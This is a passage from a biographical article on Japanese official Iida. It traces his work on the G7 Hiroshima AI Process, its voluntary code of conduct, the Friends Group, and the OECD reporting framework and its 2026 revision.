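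The public accounts do not mention Iida in connection with the merger, although he was well placed to help with it because he chaired the OECD committee and had held office in GPAI. In May 2025, Uroš Poluga was the co-chair who spoke about the partnership's future at a workshop in Tokyo (ITU Association of Japan, 2025), so Iida had probably left his GPAI post by then.

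## Assistant Vice-Minister and chair of the Hiroshima AI Process group, from 2023

In 2023 Iida chaired two groups of G7 officials, one for general digital policy and one that negotiated the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's response to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request). Over the next two years he presented the results to governments outside the G7, first as Assistant Vice-Minister for International Affairs at MIC and later as an adviser to the ministry.

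### Rank and later titles

Politicians hold the top posts at MIC: the minister, two state ministers and three parliamentary vice-ministers. The most senior career official is the administrative vice-minister (総務事務次官). The organisation chart in MIC's recruitment brochure, *総合職採用案内2026*, places three vice-ministers for policy coordination (総務審議官) next. An assistant vice-minister, as the English title implies, is a career official below these four.

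More senior officials represented the ministry on formal occasions. Hiroshi Yoshida, a vice-minister for policy coordination, presented the Hiroshima process at a 2024 event of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the agency's *AI Governance Day*. Takuo Imagawa, who later held the same rank, accompanied Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba to the G7 summit in June 2025.

The earliest dated use of Iida's title of Assistant Vice-Minister is from April 2024, when CSIS also described him as a "former" deputy director-general. He may therefore not yet have held the rank when he chaired the 2023 negotiations. A conference biography from August 2024 still gives the older title, probably because nobody had updated it.

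The Japanese name of the post is uncertain. It may be 特別交渉官 ("special negotiator"), the title MIC gave him in its account of a February 2025 meeting. Both titles suit an official who negotiates with other governments, and the dates are close enough for a single post. But no readily available document pairs the two titles, and he could have changed jobs between June 2024 and the February meeting, since Japanese ministries often move officials in the summer.

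By May 2025 he was an adviser, with the title "Special Policy Adviser to Minister" in his Asia Tech x Singapore biography. On his own slides that November he used 参与 (*san'yo*), a title Japanese ministries commonly give to outside experts and retired senior officials. He had joined the government 37 years earlier and had probably left the regular civil service by then. He still listed himself as chair of the Friends Group.

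Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025), a summary and transcript of a June 2025 Internet Governance Forum session, calls Iida a "former Assistant Prime Minister" of his ministry, a post that does not exist. He almost certainly said "Assistant Vice-Minister". The same passage of the transcript misspells ChatGPT as "CHAP-GPT" and garbles the names of two panellists. The word "former" is probably right, and it fits the adviser title of the month before.

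### The 2023 negotiation

Japan took over the G7 presidency in January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. As in 2016, Iida chaired the group of officials who prepared the digital ministers' meeting. The group was now called the Digital and Tech Working Group. The ministers met in Takasaki at the end of April and the leaders in Hiroshima three weeks later.

At the summit, the leaders called for talks on how to govern generative AI, and the process began the same month, according to *Economic Diplomacy* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In announcing an interview with Iida, CSIS wrote that his working group "drove the launch". The Japanese government had provided funding for the interview, so this is not an independent judgement.

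A separate Hiroshima AI Process Working Group, also chaired by Iida, then met online to negotiate the texts. Its members discussed which risks and opportunities of generative AI mattered most, and worked on guiding principles and a code of conduct. The G7 issued the code in October 2023. The leaders' statement in December included a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" with four parts: the analysis of risks and opportunities, the principles, the code, and joint projects on tools and good practice.

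The negotiation took about seven months, whereas three years passed between Japan's first AI proposal in 2016 and the OECD AI Principles. Iida's group could start from those principles, which he later said had "paved a robust foundation" for AI governance. The G7 is also much smaller than the OECD, but its members still had to reconcile different approaches. The European Union was writing a binding AI law, while Japan preferred guidance.

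### What the code contains

The principles are for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and the code is for the organisations that develop it. They cover much the same ground. Iida (2024), in *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, a set of slides from June of that year, outlined several of the principles, and the code's 11 actions follow them closely. Under the code, developers should:

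- identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
- share information about incidents and risks with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers;
- adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, including privacy policies;
- protect their systems against intruders, cyberattacks and disloyal staff;
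- help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
- give priority to research that makes AI safer, and to its use for the world's most serious problems;
- look after the quality of their data and protect personal information.

Some of this is fairly specific. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a study of what AI companies disclose before releasing a model, points to the request that developers share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities, including unintended ones. Other parts give developers more discretion. For instance, they need to watermark content only "where technically feasible", and each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

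The code is voluntary and has no penalties, and it had no list of signatories. A year after the G7 issued it, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* noted that the companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 had not explicitly endorsed it. Those companies included most of the leading developers, for whom the G7 had written the code.

The general wording has drawn criticism too. *The Gender Code* (2025) found that neither the principles nor the code mentions gender, and that the code does not call for diverse development teams. The paper accepted that the duties to reduce risks and maintain good data could cover harms that affect women in particular, but whether they do in practice depends on the company.

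### The Kyoto forum and his public case

Japan hosted the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023, while the negotiation was still under way. According to a biography from APrIGF (2024), the forum's Asia-Pacific counterpart, Iida was one of the ministry's hosts and attendance was the highest ever. His duties as an organiser are not public, but he moderated a session on generative AI on 8 October and also spoke about GPAI.

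The easiest record of that session to find is Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023), a computer-generated summary of the transcript. It describes Japan as taking a "non-binding software approach", where "software" must be a mishearing of "soft law", the usual term for rules without legal force. According to the summary, Iida argued that discussing the risks openly would help people make the best use of AI, and speakers stressed that different countries' rules should be interoperable.

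Countries' rules can differ and still be interoperable if a company can satisfy each of them with much the same tests and documents. In later slides, for example, Iida compared the Hiroshima code with the guide to AI governance that the ten-country Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published in February 2024. He found the main content equivalent, although the ASEAN guide also advises governments. Japan proposed to share its experience of applying the code so that companies could work with both. Japan's own guidelines for AI businesses already include the Hiroshima principles.

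A voluntary code can only partly achieve this, because a company that follows it must also obey the European Union's AI Act and every other binding law. At the June 2025 forum, which Iida also moderated, Melinda Claybaugh of Meta still warned that inconsistent rules would make it hard to offer a technology worldwide. Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission was less worried and pointed out that many of the frameworks share a risk-based approach.

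Iida explained the process at the same session, saying that the G7 wanted to "respond to the new risks and the challenges brought by generative AI". He also told the panel that Japan had passed an AI law the month before, and that the law contained "a lot of reflections" of the OECD AI Principles.

His third theme was wider membership, on which he faced criticism from the start. At Kyoto the Brazilian diplomat Luciano Mazza de Andrade praised Japan's leadership but wanted more dialogue with other international organisations and a more inclusive discussion at the United Nations. Seven governments and the EU had written a code for companies whose products people use everywhere. In 2025 Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry told Iida's panel that power over AI lay with a few companies in a few countries. He wanted developing countries to have a part in decisions. He also wanted them to have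 affordable computing power and data that represented them, which the Hiroshima texts do little to address.

### The Friends Group

Prime Minister Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 at an event during the OECD's ministerial meeting in Paris, where Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke by video link. Each member declares that it supports the spirit of the process but takes on no legal duties.

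Iida's slides from the following month list 53 members, of which 32 were the G7 and the EU with its member states. India, Singapore, Mexico, Kenya and Nigeria had also joined. The group had more members than the G20 but lacked China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, which were among the G20's most important countries and had all accepted its AI Principles in 2019. By October 2025 the group had grown to 58, with Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam among the newcomers.

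Iida chaired its first in-person meeting in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. Senior officials from about 40 countries and regions discussed the opportunities and risks of AI, how to govern it and how to cooperate. The Japanese hosts wanted to expand the membership, train officials from developing countries in AI policy, and persuade companies from more countries to report on how they followed the code. MIC, as host, wrote afterwards that the participants strongly supported Japan's leadership.

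At the meeting Japan also announced a "Partners Community" of companies and organisations that help the group. The 16 founders included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese technology companies, the World Bank and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing AI risks. Partners take on no financial or other obligations.

The G7 leaders mentioned both the process and the group when they met in Canada in June 2025, but they focused less on AI's risks, which had been the main subject in 2023. According to Iida's slides, their statement on AI covered using it in government, helping small companies adopt it, its role in solving energy problems, and partnerships with developing countries. They cited the Hiroshima process as a way to build trust between businesses and consumers so that more companies would use AI.

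The second in-person meeting took place in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Only 34 of the group's 66 members attended, along with 32 of the 38 partner organisations and Brazil as an observer. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) names ministers, speakers and the moderators of the working sessions, but not Iida. Imagawa gave the ministry's presentation. No public source documents a role for Iida in the process in 2026. He may have attended without a speaking part or handed over the chair.

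MIC's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* summarises the participants' plan of voluntary actions for the following year. The plan includes workshops on the OECD AI Principles, a World Bank course on AI skills, and a website where members share examples of useful AI. MIC, Singapore's media and technology regulator and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea are also to study how companies' Hiroshima reports could fit in with national rules, a subject Iida had raised in Kyoto. The plan names the participants in each project, so outsiders can check whether they carried it out.

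### The reporting framework

Outsiders had no way to tell who followed the voluntary code, so in 2024 the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to find ways to monitor its use. The OECD launched a public questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025, as its *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) describes.

Organisations report their own practices by filling in the questionnaire online, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questionnaire's seven sections cover the code's 11 actions through yes-or-no and free-text questions. Organisations explain, for example, how they define and classify AI risks and whether they label or watermark the content their systems produce.

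By 5 June 2025 there were 20 reports, nearly all of them from April. Iida's slides list them:

| | Reports |
|---|---|
| **By type of organisation** | |
| Developers of AI | 10 |
| Companies that deploy it | 7 |
| Advisory and research bodies | 3 |
| **By country** | |
| Japan | 7 |
| United States | 6 |
| Canada | 2 |
| Germany | 2 |
| Israel, Romania, South Korea | 1 each |

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all took part, which was a gain for a code that leading developers had not explicitly endorsed six months earlier. Meta and Amazon did not, although Amazon was a founding partner of the Friends Group. No reports came from Britain, France or Italy, which are all G7 members. The smallest participants included Fayston Preparatory School. Anthropic's report had 10 pages and Microsoft's had 60, which made it hard to compare even two leading developers.

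### Complaints and the revision

Arisa Ema's research group at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the companies that had reported, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and all seven Japanese ones. Iida presented the findings in his November 2025 slides.

The companies said they had to gather existing information and write new material, though some found this a useful way to learn what their own departments were doing. Staff had trouble persuading their managers to take part, because few people had heard of the Hiroshima process or saw the point of a report. The questions were often unclear about which AI systems they covered, whether companies should answer as developers or users of AI, and whether the answers were meant for regulators, business customers or the public. Companies also feared that readers would rank them or use their answers against them.

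They asked the G7 and the OECD for a shorter, less repetitive questionnaire and more publicity. They also wanted readers to give companies credit for reporting and not rank them. The first request is reasonable, but the second conflicts with the framework's purpose. The OECD presents it as a way to make companies' measures comparable, and a customer who compares two companies will usually conclude that one is better. A company that can report without any risk of criticism also has less reason to improve.

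Outside reviewers had nearly the opposite complaint. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the safety measures that large companies disclose, they found the first reports too general, inconsistent in scope, and hard to compare or verify. Unclear questions probably explain some of this, since a company that does not know who will read its answers and fears being ranked is likely to answer vaguely.

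The OECD began testing a revised questionnaire in March 2026 and launched it as version 2.0 in Paris in late May. OECD (2026) described it as streamlined and meant especially for small and medium-sized companies. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, explained that several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one applies it. The new version also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and has more room for companies that use AI without developing it.

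This meets the requests for simpler questions and a clearer place for deployers. It does less to address companies' fear of being ranked, because tick-box answers are easier to compare. Organisations still submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025.

At least one of the companies, Salesforce, is enthusiastic. Paula Goldman, its chief ethics officer, wrote in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that a common language for reporting would help companies cope with conflicting national rules, which is close to Iida's argument for interoperability. Salesforce helped to develop the new version and sells AI agents to businesses, so Goldman has a commercial interest in a voluntary system that customers trust.

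*Unmitigated?* also regards version 2.0 as an improvement, but finds a more basic gap. A company can describe its process for managing risk without naming any risk it faces or explaining what it does about it. The study recommends that companies report against an existing list of safety measures, such as the 72 categories of practice in the US government's framework for managing AI risk, and state which risk each measure addresses. Readers could then follow a company's progress from year to year. The OECD plans its own analysis of the new reports it receives by 15 January 2027.
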